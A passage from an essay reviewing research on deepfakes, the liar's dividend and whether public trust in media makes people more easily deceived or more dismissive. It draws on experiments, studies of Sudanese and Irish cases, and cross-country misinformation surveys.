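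The country could also matter, probably for reasons other than how trusting Germans and Americans are. The Germans had no stake in Texas or Connecticut politics, and few of them would have seen the clips before. Participants in the American experiments found half of the videos somewhat familiar, and familiar things tend to seem truer.

The biggest difference seems to be the design. Grohmann and colleagues compared the lie with an apology, not with silence, so they can't separate how much the lie helped from how much the apology hurt. The type of evidence also matters. An American politician who apologised for an offensive remark admitted to something that anyone could hear on the tape. A slurred speech could come from illness, tiredness or a bad microphone, so a politician who apologises for it confirms something that was still in doubt. Grohmann and colleagues also estimated that about a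 sixth of the gain came from people thinking the video was a deepfake. The damage done by the apology could plausibly explain the rest.

The Dutch experiment by Hameleers and Marquart avoids this problem because its control group saw a video without a fact-check. The researchers showed 788 people a genuine video of Frans Timmermans, then a senior EU official, talking about the EU's climate plan. Some participants then read an invented fact-check. One version said the video contained inaccurate claims, and the other said the climate lobby had used AI to make Timmermans say things he never said.

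Both versions made the genuine video less credible, and the effect was still there three days later. People found the deepfake accusation less believable than the milder one, but it lowered the video's credibility about as much, so an accusation can discredit a video even when people doubt the accusation. Neither version changed people's support for the climate policy. The minister's situation is somewhat different because a fact-checker is a more credible accuser than a politician defending himself.

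Hameleers and Marquart had finished their experiment by November 2022, so people were willing to doubt a genuine video before fakes recently improved. Together, the experiments suggest that video is easier to discredit than the first American results implied, but they don't show that a politician gains much by trying to discredit one.

### Two recordings in Sudan

Outside experiments, people sometimes dismiss real recordings. In *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?*, Twomey, Ching and colleagues (2023) analysed 4,869 tweets about deepfakes and the war in Ukraine from the first seven months of 2022. Much of the misinformation they found came from people calling real media deepfakes, and some users thought that world leaders had died and been replaced by deepfakes. The researchers searched only for tweets containing the word "deepfake", so they can't say how common such doubts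 were among people watching the war.

Sudan is a harder test because trust there is very low and the stakes are high. The army, under General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, has been at war since April 2023 with the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group led by the general known as Hemedti. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2025) describes limited trust in the media after successive authoritarian governments but gives no survey figure. It compares how users of X, formerly Twitter, reacted to a fake recording and to a false claim that a real recording was fake.

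In March 2024, the news presenter Jonny Gould posted a recording in which al-Burhan seemed to order attacks on civilians. The Sudanese fact-checkers Beam Reports found that it was AI-generated. Mohamed collected the 106 most-liked comments and classed 82.1% as distrusting and 9.4% as trusting.

After someone leaked a recording of the politician Mubarak Ardol and two other men making embarrassing remarks about the 2018 revolution and its leaders, Ardol falsely claimed in July 2023 that his enemies had made it with AI. Of the 105 most-liked comments, 91.4% distrusted his claim and 1.9% accepted it.

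The response to Ardol's recording counts against the strongest form of the view. If low trust made people dismiss everything, his audience should have dismissed the recording, and he would have benefited from calling it fake. Most of them rejected his denial instead. Some thought AI couldn't yet imitate the way the men talked over each other and used inside jokes and local slang. Others cited Ardol's reputation, and a few told him he wasn't important enough for anyone to bother faking. As the calculation about the minister's word would predict, people who distrust a politician don't believe his denials either, so general distrust can keep a liar from benefiting when he calls real evidence fake.

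However, the commenters did not show much skill at spotting fakes. Mohamed coded up to three reasons for each distrusting comment. Of the reasons coded for the al-Burhan recording, 37% were distrust of the person who posted it and only 10.3% mentioned AI. Another 16.4% came from people who accepted the recording as real, or at least didn't question it, but rejected Gould's account of it. One argued that the army was right to use the buildings because they stood near military sites.

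Those people were apparently deceived, but they count as distrusting. Mohamed's percentages imply that there were about 24 of them. Together with the 10 trusting commenters, they make up roughly a third of all 106, so the 9.4% figure probably understates how many people the fake fooled.

Sudanese people were also much less sceptical of a false claim that many wanted to believe. Early in the war, supporters of the army spread the story that Hemedti was dead and that footage of him alive was AI-generated. In a Beam Reports survey, 47.4% of the 378 respondents who had seen a video of him after the rumour doubted the video or were unsure about it. For people who blamed him for the war, his death would have been good news. The same public could reject Ardol's lie and still believe this one, which looks much more like selective distrust than doubt about everything.

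The evidence is thin. Mohamed coded only about 100 comments per post, all from one platform, and she did it alone, though she went over them three times. The most-liked comments reflect people who already follow an argument and feel strongly about it, and someone who quietly believed Ardol had little reason to say so under his post. Mohamed acknowledges most of this and warns against inferring beliefs directly from comments. The study also has no high-trust country for comparison, so it can't show that low trust caused the distrusting comments.

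### Whether the dividend depends on trust

No study seems to have measured the liar's dividend separately for people with high and low trust, or tested the same false denial in a high-trust country and a low-trust one. The main experiments did neither. Schiff and colleagues compared political parties, Hameleers and Marquart compared people's views on climate change, and Grohmann and colleagues left the role of scepticism to future research.

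The closest evidence about individuals comes from the German experiment, where people who trusted the media less were more likely to think that the genuine video was a deepfake. The correlation was −0.20, so trust accounted for only about 4% of the differences in how people judged the video. It also covers everyone in the experiment, including those who read the apology, so it doesn't show that the lie worked better on distrustful people. The researchers asked about trust last, so deciding that the video was a deepfake may have led people to report less trust.

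A comparison between countries doesn't support the view either. In the Netherlands, where trust in the media is fairly high, a false label damaged the credibility of a genuine video. In the United States, where few participants trusted the media, false denials mostly failed against video. If low national trust made people quick to dismiss evidence, we would expect the opposite results. But the accusation came from a supposed fact-checker in the Dutch case and from a politician in trouble in the American one, which could easily account for the difference.

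The American data are public, so researchers could at least check whether the denials worked better on people with less trust in the media. People were asked about trust only after seeing the denial, which is not ideal, though the denials barely changed their trust. A proper test would ask about trust in the press and in politicians beforehand, then use the same recording and the same denial in several countries.

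## The views that trust matters little, or that high trust is itself a risk

Some researchers think both of these views overstate the role of trust. They argue that people mostly accept whatever suits their own side, and that how far a fake spreads depends on how many people want it. Others argue that trust matters a great deal but that high trust is dangerous, because a forger can exploit the reputation of a broadcaster people believe.

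### Demand for fakes

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argue that demand limits how much misinformation people consume, and that extra supply hardly matters. Anyone who wants a false story about a minister can already find one, so software that writes a thousand more changes little. The average internet user sees very little misinformation. A small group of very active users consumes most of it, and they seek it out, often because they distrust institutions or are strong partisans.

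They don't expect better fakes to change much either, because most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets, and journalists can use AI too. They cite an estimate that AI would have to raise the appeal of misleading content 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to tip the scales. The number is so large roughly because people see far more reliable content than misleading content. For example, if a reader sees 95 reliable stories for every 5 false ones, making the false ones 20% more appealing adds one false story, but journalists can add one reliable story by making theirs only about 1% more appealing.

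This calculation is based on a yearly average, so it describes an ordinary month better than a night just before a vote when thousands of people watch the same deepfake.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan tested a similar argument on the 2024 elections in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. They reviewed every case in the magazine *WIRED*'s database of AI use in elections. In 39 of the 78 cases, they found no intent to deceive. In one, a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his voice to read his typed messages to voters. For the other 39, they estimated that making a similar fake without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or a voice actor, would never have cost more than a few hundred dollars. Campaigners against Kamala Harris, for instance, slowed a recording without using AI to make her seem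 to slur. In the American election, such cheapfakes were seven times as common as AI-made fakes.

Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that successful misinformation reaches people who already agree with its message, and that these people don't need a sophisticated fake. Opponents are very hard to convince, however good the fake is.

But the database contains only the cases that somebody noticed, and the most convincing fakes are the least likely to be noticed. A similar list from the German Marshall Fund, which covered a slightly longer period, had 133 entries. The costs also leave out the difficulty of finding an impersonator who is willing to help and keep quiet, which a forger without AI has to do. In 2024 a New Orleans magician cloned Joe Biden's voice for a robocall in 20 minutes for one dollar, without an impersonator, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*.

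If demand limits how far fakes spread, politicians matter more than software, because they can put a fake in front of people who want it. Slovak politicians shared a fake in 2023. In 2024, Donald Trump shared pictures of Taylor Swift fans in "Swifties for Trump" shirts, some of them AI-made, and many news outlets blamed AI. Two of the pictures were real photographs of a supporter, and Trump's millions of followers would have seen the post with or without AI. AI also did not drive the spread of the false story that immigrants in Ohio were eating people's pets, which Trump repeated in a televised debate.

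### Better and cheaper fakes

Video generators have improved a great deal since Kapoor and Narayanan wrote at the end of 2024. Simon and Altay returned to the subject in *Generative AI and elections* and still called the concerns overblown on the available evidence.

*Generative Propaganda* (2025) gives a different reason why deceptive deepfakes have been rarer than people feared. It found that influencers and political consultants often make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote a candidate, to limit legal and reputational risks. It also found that social context largely determines whether the content catches on. The paper contrasts this with explanations based on the quality and cost of fakes, or on the difficulty of distributing them, which Kapoor and Narayanan had emphasised in earlier essays. If legal and reputational risks are a large part of why deceptive deepfakes are rare,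 they should deter an anonymous forger much less than a consultant with clients.

There is also some evidence that quality matters once a person has seen the fake. PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* describes an experiment in which researchers mixed invented political scandals into a set of news stories. Some people read the invented story, while others heard or watched a deepfake of it. Of those who read it, 6% falsely remembered the event, compared with 14% for the deepfakes and 25% for a better deepfake from a paid service. Effects on political attitudes were modest, and absent for one of the two scandals. So a better fake produced more false memories but didn't necessarily reduce support for the politician by much, which is about what Simon and colleagues would expect.

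### Telling loyalty apart from trust

Loyalty and trust are hard to separate because people who oppose a government also tend to distrust the institutions they associate with it. The table shows how four voters would judge the fake recording of the interior minister if only loyalty or only trust mattered.

| Voter | If loyalty decides | If trust decides |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the minister, trusts the broadcaster | Rejects it | Rejects it |
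| Supports the minister, distrusts the broadcaster | Rejects it | Believes it |
| Opposes the minister, trusts the broadcaster | Believes it | Rejects it |
| Opposes the minister, distrusts the broadcaster | Believes it | Believes it |

Only evidence about the two kinds of voter in the middle rows can settle the argument, and those voters are probably the rarest. The 2017 German panel came closest to isolating the effect of trust, because it controlled for ideology and still found a modest effect. But it included almost no false headlines that would please the government's supporters.

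Other results favour loyalty as the explanation. In the six-country study by Humprecht, Esser and colleagues, support for populist parties predicted spreading disinformation more consistently than trust in the news did. Some of the Sudanese comments also looked like motivated reasoning. But loyalty can't explain everything, because in the American experiments the denial meant to rally supporters also raised support for politicians among people in the opposing party.

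Trust looks more important again when countries are compared. Simon and colleagues cite research showing that conspiracy theories are more popular in more corrupt countries, although people can find them online everywhere. All these countries have partisans, so partisanship alone doesn't explain the difference well. Corruption gives people good reason to distrust officials and may make them more willing to believe false stories about them. The conduct of a country's institutions might therefore affect how many people believe a fake, while partisan loyalty determines which people do.

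Simon and colleagues also admit that most of their evidence comes from wealthy democracies with competitive media, and that AI may do more harm elsewhere.

### A fake bulletin in Ireland

The danger of high trust is easiest to see in a fake that has little to do with loyalty. One such fake appeared in Ireland in October 2025, three days before the presidential election.

*Meta removes AI video purporting to show Catherine Connolly quitting presidential race* (Irish Times, 2025) describes a video imitating the Nine O'Clock News on RTÉ, the Irish public broadcaster, which appeared on Facebook and YouTube on the evening of Tuesday 21 October. An AI version of the newsreader Sharon Ní Bheoláin announced that Connolly, the leading candidate, had withdrawn. A fake Connolly confirmed this "with great regret", and somebody in a fake crowd called out "No, Catherine". A copy of RTÉ's political correspondent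 Paul Cunningham then said that Friday's vote was cancelled and that Connolly's rival Heather Humphreys would become president automatically.

Aidan O'Brien, who analyses deepfakes at Dublin City University, told RTÉ that the fake bulletin was far better than any other deepfake of the campaign. According to RTÉ's *Fresh AI concerns after quality of election deepfake*, the forger mixed genuine and AI-made footage, copied the studio set and graphics correctly, and got the pronunciation of Irish names right, which O'Brien took as a sign that the maker knew Irish politics well. It is hard to see how anyone could have made the bulletin for a few hundred dollars without AI, since it needed convincing copies of three well-known people.

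Nobody has publicly identified who made the Catherine Connolly deepfake. In the Irish Examiner's *Who's behind the Catherine Connolly deepfake video, and why?* (2025), the campaigner Liz Carolan lists four possible motives: changing the election result, spreading distrust in the process, advertising a deepfake business and amusement. She doubts the first, because the clip didn't clearly benefit either candidate.

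The Irish Times reported almost 30,000 views and nearly 200 shares on Facebook for the Connolly deepfake, whereas The Journal's *Connolly slams 'malicious' AI-generated deepfake claiming she dropped out of Presidential race* reported more than 160,000 views on Facebook alone. The account's other videos may explain some of the gap. Even 160,000 views would equal only about 3% of Ireland's population, and some of them will have been repeat views or come from abroad.

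The Electoral Commission responded quickly. Its head, Art O'Leary, told a parliamentary committee that staff noticed the clip at 10.30 p.m., within minutes of its appearance, and contacted Facebook's owner, Meta, before midnight. The Irish Examiner's *Stopping deepfake videos from going viral is like 'whack-a-mole'* quotes him as saying that the account was gone by the time everyone got up. The Irish Times reported that the video was online for almost 12 hours, which would mean it stayed up until mid-morning. YouTube also removed it, while X left it up and said it would label it as manipulated. Connolly said in a statement that she was still a candidate.

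Fame probably helped get the Connolly clip removed. O'Brien and Culloty (2026), in *Are Tech Companies Meeting Obligations to Protect Elections?*, report on 177 posts and accounts that their organisation flagged to platforms around this election. Of the 26 items containing AI-made content, the platforms acted on only half, and Meta's platforms acted on none. *Irish Presidential Election 2025* (2025), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue and an Irish campaign group, identified 43 election posts with AI-made media, only 14% of which were labelled as such. The Connolly clip was an exception, but the vast majority were of low quality, so a simple count of Irish fakes still supports the limited-effects argument.

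Connolly won with about 63% of first-preference votes. That doesn't show that the clip failed, because she had led Humphreys by 38% to 20% in a poll the week before and could have lost many votes and still won. Turnout was 45.8%, slightly higher than at the previous presidential election, according to International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that monitors elections. So there is no obvious sign that people stayed at home because they thought the vote had been cancelled, though a small effect wouldn't show up in the turnout figure.

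### Who believed it

No published poll seems to have asked people whether they believed the bulletin. RTÉ reported that some people commenting under the video dismissed it and others apparently took it as real, but its report doesn't indicate the proportions.

Coimisiún Toghcháin's *Presidential Election Study Gives Insights on Voter and Non-Voter Motivations and Experiences* (2026) summarises three rounds of interviews with 1,312 people, commissioned by the Electoral Commission. The clip appeared in the middle of the second round, which ran from 17 to 23 October. The summary doesn't mention the clip. Of the five most common reasons it lists for not voting, being away on the day came first, at 24%. The commission shares the raw data on request, so researchers could compare answers given before and after the clip appeared. But the final debate took place on the same night and might also have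 changed people's answers.

People's trust in RTÉ was probably the main reason to copy it. *Digital News Report Ireland* (2026), funded by the country's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, found that 71% of people trusted RTÉ News that year. Facebook had also just overtaken news websites and apps as the leading source of news video, with 27% using it in the past week compared with 23%, so an RTÉ clip in a Facebook feed would have looked quite normal.

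A rough calculation shows how the borrowed trust might make a viewer easier to fool. Her belief in the story is about the chance she gives that the clip is really RTÉ's, multiplied by the chance she gives that RTÉ is right. If a trusting viewer puts these at 80% and 95%, she gives the story a 76% chance of being true. Her neighbour, who also gives the clip an 80% chance of being RTÉ's but expects RTÉ to be right only half the time, gives the story a 40% chance.

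But the neighbour's 50% is probably too low. Someone can think RTÉ is biased towards the government without thinking it would invent a candidate's withdrawal. The neighbour may well give RTÉ 95% too on a simple fact like that, in which case the clip fools both women equally.

A viewer can also check whether news outlets are reporting the story. Barry Scannell, a lawyer who advises the Irish government on AI, found the clip so realistic that he looked for the story on RTÉ's website and other news sites. If the trusting viewer does the same, finds nothing, and lowers her estimate of the chance that the clip is RTÉ's to 5%, her belief in the story falls to about 5%. The same check works for her neighbour, who distrusts RTÉ, because the clip is presented as an RTÉ broadcast. It works less well for supposedly leaked recordings, because an outlet's silence proves little to someone who thinks it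 is covering up the leak.

A forger who imitates a news brand needs one that most people believe, so forgers have more to copy in a country with several such brands. In Slovakia, by contrast, a majority trusted only one of 15 brands in 2026, and the fake recording of 2023 was made to sound like a private conversation, so it didn't need a newsreader. Perhaps forgers choose the format that suits the public's trust, but two cases are far too few to tell.

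### Irish trust in news after the clip

Trust in news in Ireland fell from 51% in 2025 to 42% in 2026. The 2026 survey began less than three months after the clip, which may have contributed to the fall, but the timing alone doesn't show that it did.

Trust in news fell in 29 of the 48 markets in 2026, according to the University of Oxford's *Trust in news is at a ten-year low*, although only the Philippines had a bigger drop than Ireland. Ireland's 2025 figure was also unusually high. The Reuters Institute's *Ireland* (2026) gives 46% for 2024, so more than half of the fall only reversed the previous year's rise.

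The strongest reason to doubt that the forged bulletin damaged trust is that trust in RTÉ itself didn't change. One would expect the forged brand to suffer first. Suiter thinks people have lost faith in the places where they come across news. Only 16% trusted news on social media and 14% trusted news from AI chatbots, while 51% trusted the news they used themselves. The share of people concerned about telling real from fake online rose from 68% to 71%. The clip, along with other fakes, may have contributed a little to that concern, but the survey can't isolate its effect.

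### Whether trusting people are gullible

The Japanese social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi disputed the idea that trusting people are easier to fool, which people who see high trust as a risk usually assume. He defined trust as a default expectation that strangers will behave decently, and gullibility as ignoring the signs that a particular stranger won't, so a person can be trusting without being gullible.

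In *Trust, Gullibility, and Social Intelligence*, Yamagishi, Kikuchi and Kosugi (1999) measured people's general trust with a questionnaire. In one kind of experiment, participants read good or bad information about the past conduct of someone who had a chance to behave dishonestly, then estimated how likely that person was to be honest. Trusting participants responded more strongly to signs of untrustworthiness than distrustful ones did.

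In another experiment, students talked in groups about an everyday topic, then played a game for money in which each player could cooperate or profit at a partner's expense. They also guessed what their partners would do. The trusting students guessed more accurately, so they were not just assuming the best of everyone.

Yamagishi's explanation is that trusting people deal with more strangers, are sometimes cheated, and learn what to look for. Distrustful people avoid strangers, so they stay safe but learn little. It might also be that being good at reading others makes people more trusting, because they can trust at less risk.

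*Not Pollyannas* (Carter and Weber, 2010) found something similar using videos of job interviews in which some candidates lied. Participants with higher general trust were better at identifying the liars, although most people expect distrustful people to be better at it.

This may carry over poorly to deepfakes. Yamagishi measured trust in strangers, not in broadcasters, and a person may have much of one and little of the other. His participants also judged real people, whose behaviour can reveal their intentions. The fake Ní Bheoláin had no intentions to reveal, and the best clue was the name of the Facebook account, "RTÉ News AI". Spotting that takes a habit of checking where clips come from, not skill at reading faces.

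The learning might not carry over to deepfakes either, because a person who believes one may never find out it was fake, whereas a person who lends money to a dishonest stranger finds out when it isn't repaid. Where corrections reach people, as in Ireland, trusting viewers could learn from their mistakes as Yamagishi describes. That would fit the four-country survey by Boulianne and colleagues, in which people with more confidence in the news admitted more often to having shared misinformation.

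Yamagishi also distinguished trust from assurance, the expectation that people will behave well because misbehaving would be against their own interests. Reliance on RTÉ is partly assurance, since the law and a regulator limit what it can broadcast. He thought people who live with a lot of assurance get little practice in judging strangers. If he was right, viewers who have never had reason to doubt the evening news may be the least prepared for a forged version of it, even if they are good at spotting a dishonest colleague.

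## What experiments in many countries find about trust and judging fakes

Yamagishi's students judged people they had just been talking to. To find out whether trust helps or harms a whole public, researchers would have to show the same true and false items to people in many countries and ask how much those people trust their institutions. Several teams have run the same items in many countries, but hardly any have also asked about trust, so their work is better evidence of how countries differ than of why.

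### Discernment and response bias

Psychologists use signal detection theory to measure deception and dismissal together. They assume that each item gives a viewer some impression of being genuine, and that she accepts the item if that impression is strong enough to pass her threshold. True items tend to make a stronger impression than fakes, but the two groups overlap. Discernment, written d′, is how much stronger an impression the average true item makes than the average fake. Response bias, written c, describes where she sets her threshold.

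Researchers can calculate both from H, the share of true items that people accept, and F, the share of fakes that they accept:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A share of 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 40% becomes −0.25. If d′ is 0, people accept fakes as often as true items. A negative c means they lean towards accepting items, and a positive c towards rejecting them.

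Suppose that in a new pair of hypothetical countries, people in A accept 80% of true items and 40% of fakes, while people in B accept 60% and 20%. In both countries d′ is about 1.10, but c is −0.29 in A and +0.29 in B. The two publics are equally good at telling true items from fakes. The only difference is that people in B need more convincing before they accept an item.

| Country | True items accepted | Fakes accepted | d′ | c | Mistakes per 100 items, if 5 are fake | Mistakes per 100 items, if 50 are fake |
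|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 40% | 1.10 | −0.29 | 21 | 30 |
| B | 60% | 20% | 1.10 | +0.29 | 39 | 30 |
| C | 95% | 71% | 1.09 | −1.10 | 8 | 38 |

When only 5 items in 100 are fake, people in B believe one fewer fake than people in A but reject 19 more true items. Their caution reduces their total mistakes only when more than half of what they see is fake, which might be true of a partisan messaging group at times but is hardly true of the news. This count treats all mistakes as equal, but believing one fake recording of vote-rigging two days before an election could do more harm than doubting 19 ordinary stories.

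The formula matters for Country C because its people accept nearly everything, which narrows the gap between the two shares to 24 points, compared with 40 in A and B. Subtracting one share from the other would make them look worse at spotting fakes, although their d′ is almost the same. Altay and Pfänder, in *How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation?*, criticise simple subtraction for this reason, but most of the studies below use it.

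### Whether people lean towards doubt

*Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025), the largest review of how people judge news, combined 67 publications in which 194,438 people from 40 countries rated the accuracy of true headlines and headlines that fact-checkers had found to be false. On average, people rated the true ones much higher, by 1.12 standard deviations.

Pfänder and Altay measured the lean by comparing how far people's ratings fell short of perfect on true and false headlines. People in country B, for example, go wrong on 40% of true items and 20% of fakes, so they lean towards doubt by 20 points. The real participants also leaned towards doubt, by 0.32 standard deviations, a small effect. In the studies with data on individuals, about 80% of people rated true headlines above false ones, and 59% leaned towards doubt. The main results held when Pfänder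 and Altay used d′ and c to recalculate them for those studies.

This supports people who worry more about dismissal than about deception, at least for headlines. Pfänder and Altay didn't test whether the lean towards doubt is related to trust, but they did compare the United States with everywhere else. Discernment was somewhat higher in the American studies (about 1.22 standard deviations, against 0.99), and the lean towards doubt was about the same. Americans have little trust in their media, so if low trust made a public dismissive, one might expect a stronger lean in the American studies. But the comparison is weak, because the "everywhere else" group mixes high-trust and low-trust countries and the studies used different headlines. Only 6% of the participants were in Asia and 2% in Africa.

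Politics had a clearer effect. People were no worse at telling true from false when a headline suited their own side, but they were much readier to call a headline false when it suited the other side, by 0.78 standard deviations. Political loyalty therefore seems to change how readily people reject a headline, but not how well they tell true from false. This fits the argument that people accept what they want to hear, or at least reject what they don't.

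The results also depend heavily on the choice of headlines. Nearly all the false ones came from fact-checking websites, so they may be unusually obvious fakes. In three American studies with 10,170 participants, researchers collected headlines as outlets published them and had people rate them shortly afterwards. Those participants were worse at telling true from false, and they leaned towards belief. A deepfake that appears on the eve of a vote, before anyone has checked it, is much more like these new headlines than the fact-checked ones.

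People may also judge recordings and pictures differently from headlines. Frank, Herbert and colleagues (2023), in *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries*, asked 3,002 people in the United States, Germany and China to say whether speech, photographs of faces or short news articles were human-made or machine-made. Each person judged one type of media, and half of the items were synthetic. In all three countries, people thought most of the items were human-made. Average accuracy was below 50% for faces and never above 60% for speech or text. The fakes were made with tools from 2022 or earlier, and current tools are considerably better.

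People who are wary of headlines can still believe a synthetic face or voice is real. One reason is that judging whether something is true is different from judging whether a person made it. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, therefore asked 1,054 people both questions about news articles. Political speeches may be easier to judge than faces, since viewers can ask whether a politician would really say such a thing. In *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, 2,215 participants judged 44 real and invented speeches, and did better than guessing but far from perfectly.

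### Whether countries differ in belief or in doubt

People in low-trust countries should accept more fakes if low trust makes them easier to deceive, and fewer true items if it makes them dismissive. The experiment by Arechar, Allen and colleagues in *Understanding and combatting misinformation across 16 countries on six continents* comes closest to separating these effects. Between February and April 2021, they recruited 34,286 social media users. About a quarter rated the accuracy of ten true and ten false headlines about Covid-19, and the rest answered questions about sharing them. The headlines were plain text, translated for each country from the same pool of 45.

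In all 16 countries, people on average rated the true headlines as more accurate than the false ones. Ratings of the true headlines differed little between countries, while ratings of the false ones differed a lot. Indians rated the false headlines more than twice as accurate as Britons did. A tendency to give high ratings can't explain this by itself, because it would have raised the ratings of the true headlines too.

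On this evidence countries differ in deception much more than in dismissal, which is a point against the view that some publics reject everything. It doesn't follow that the deceived countries are the low-trust ones. Arechar and colleagues compared discernment with inequality, income, culture, corruption, political freedom and human development, but not with trust in institutions. Discernment was higher in countries with more open political systems, more individualistic cultures and less acceptance of unequal power. The lowest three were China, Saudi Arabia and India. China is an awkward case for anyone who thinks trust protects a country, because it later came top of Edelman's ranking for trust in the media. (It is equally awkward for anyone who takes Edelman's ranking as a sign that the media deserve it.)

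Familiarity with the headlines is another possible explanation. The researchers tried to choose ones of worldwide interest, but people in some countries had probably seen more corrections of them by early 2021. The samples were also online and, in several countries, better educated than the population.

Four years later, Stefkovics and Gere (2026), in *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news*, ran a similar test with 27,227 participants in 27 European countries. In May and June 2025, each person judged eight short news items about Russia's war in Ukraine, each with a photograph. Half the items were false, and half were made by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that wrote the text and created the picture from a one-line headline.

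Participants thought that 57% of the true items and 34% of the false ones were mostly or completely real. These shares give a d′ of about 0.59 and a c of about +0.12, so the participants were much less discerning than the invented publics in the table and leaned slightly towards doubt. Both figures are rough, because pooling the shares treats 27 countries as one person. If 5 items in 100 were fake, somebody judging at these rates would make about 43 mistakes, about 41 of them rejections of true stories. Whether AI had produced an item made little difference, as people rated 47% of the AI-made items as real and 44% of the others.

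In every country, people tended to rate the true items higher. The size of the gap varied, but Stefkovics and Gere saw no clear regional pattern in it. People in countries that border Russia or Ukraine gave almost the same answers as people in the other countries. We can't learn much about trust from that comparison, because the border countries include Finland at one end of the trust table and Slovakia and Hungary at the other.

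Stefkovics and Gere don't show whether people in low-trust countries accepted more fakes, fewer true stories, or both. For each country they plot the gap between the ratings of true and false items, and that gap can be small because people believe fakes or because they doubt the news. They also don't compare the countries by trust. They have published their data, however, so the most useful inexpensive test available would be to calculate H and F for each country and compare them with its trust figure.

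Stefkovics and Gere cite one result that points towards more deception where trust is lower. Hameleers and colleagues found that fewer people in Northern and Western Europe than in Southern and Eastern Europe believed false information about the war. Stefkovics and Gere suggest that their own experiment removed what normally makes countries differ, such as who published a story and whose side it was on.

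A smaller study, Montolio and Riambau's *The Ability to Detect and Likelihood to Disseminate Fake Headlines* (2025), found modest differences. YouGov surveyed about 800 people in Germany, Ireland, Poland and Spain in summer 2024. Respondents estimated the probability that each text headline was true. Some of the false headlines came from the fact-checking site Snopes, and the researchers made up others so that nobody could argue they were true.

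| Country | Average probability given to true headlines | To false headlines from Snopes | To invented headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 53% | 43% | 43% |
| Ireland | 54% | 42% | 44% |
| Poland | 52% | 45% | 44% |
| Spain | 55% | 43% | 44% |

Poles distinguished least between true and false headlines, but the four countries differed by only a few points, with around 200 people in each. In all four, the typical answer was close to undecided.

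### Deepfakes people have seen before

None of those experiments used video, but *Social Media News Use Amplifies the Illusory Truth Effects of Viral Deepfakes* (Ahmed, Bee and colleagues, 2024) did. It surveyed 8,070 people in Singapore, China, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand, Vietnam and the United States. Respondents watched deepfakes of Kim Kardashian, Mark Zuckerberg, Vladimir Putin and Tom Cruise that had already gone viral on social media.

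In every country, people who had come across a clip before were more likely to believe its claim than people seeing it for the first time. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. Familiar claims are easier to take in, and people mistake that ease for a sign that the claim is true. The effect was stronger among those who relied on social media for news. NTU Singapore's *Repeated exposure to deepfakes makes you more likely to believe their claims* (2025) also reports that higher cognitive ability didn't protect them from it.

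But this was a survey, so the researchers didn't control who had already seen the clips, and credulous people may spend more time where deepfakes circulate. Experiments with headlines do offer some support. The Max Planck Society's *Educated but easily fooled?* reports that, across 31 pooled American experiments, familiarity had the strongest effect of all the factors examined.

If repetition works this way everywhere, a country's trust could matter indirectly, through how often its people see the same fake. Ahmed and colleagues did not test this. They found that, of the people in eight countries, Singaporeans were the least likely to believe the deepfakes, followed by Vietnamese and Filipinos. *False failures, real distrust* reports an experiment in which Singaporeans distrusted their government less than Americans did, and a deepfake raised distrust in the United States but not in Singapore.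 But one country's result can't establish that trust was the reason Singaporeans were less likely to believe the deepfakes.

### What the studies find about trust itself

The only evidence on trust in these experiments compares individuals, and most of it shows very little link between trust and judging fakes. Arechar and colleagues asked participants how far they trusted the people they dealt with in daily life. One standard deviation more trust went with 0.4 percentage points more discernment, and the true figure could easily be zero. By comparison, the figure was 4.9 points for people who said accuracy mattered to them when sharing and 4.5 points for people who valued democracy. Trusting people were therefore neither more gullible, which those who see high trust as a risk might expect, nor noticeably more discerning, which Yamagishi might have hoped for.

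Montolio and Riambau asked about trust in newspapers, which is different from trust in neighbours. They found that people who trusted newspapers gave headlines about the same probability of being true as other people did, with an estimated difference of −0.3 points on the 100-point scale and a standard error of 0.5. People who thought elections were fair gave slightly higher probabilities, by about 1.1 points, but the evidence for this difference is weak. These estimates combine true and false headlines, so they describe a general readiness to believe and can't show whether trust helps people tell true headlines from false ones.

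Stefkovics and Gere mention trust in their abstract as one of the traits associated with different judgements, but none of the models they describe includes it, and the article gives no coefficient for it.

The exception is Frank and colleagues, who found that generalised trust, meaning trust in public institutions or in people outside one's own group, had a significant effect on people's answers about speech, faces and text. They also cite an earlier study in which people with more general trust were more willing to accept friend requests from machine-made LinkedIn profiles. That may be only because trusting people accept more requests of every kind, not because they are worse at spotting fakes.

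Institutional trust may still matter despite these results. If it protects people mainly by making them believe corrections, these experiments could hardly detect that effect, because the participants had no broadcaster to consult. Arechar and colleagues showed their headlines without any source, and Stefkovics and Gere note that their own items lacked the usual clues to credibility. Showing a source may not be enough to test the effect, since Pfänder and Altay found no significant difference between studies that displayed one and studies that didn't. But a small logo beside a headline is very different from a newsreader announcing that a recording is fake.

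Age is the other limitation, as the table shows.

| Study | Countries | What people judged | Age of the fakes | Trust measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfänder and Altay | 40 | Headlines, some with pictures | Early 2024 or older | No |
| Arechar and colleagues | 16 | Text headlines | Early 2021 or older | In people met in daily life |
| Frank and colleagues | 3 | Speech, faces and text | 2022 or older | Generalised trust |
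| Ahmed and colleagues | 8 | Deepfake videos | 2024 or older | None reported |
| Montolio and Riambau | 4 | Text headlines | 2024 or older | In newspapers and elections |
| Stefkovics and Gere | 27 | Short news items with a photograph | 2025 or older | None reported |

The newest fakes in these studies are text and still pictures, and the videos are at least two years old. No study in the table used a cloned voice or a generated video of the quality now available, although those are the fakes people worry about before elections.

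### Fakes that do harm without convincing anyone

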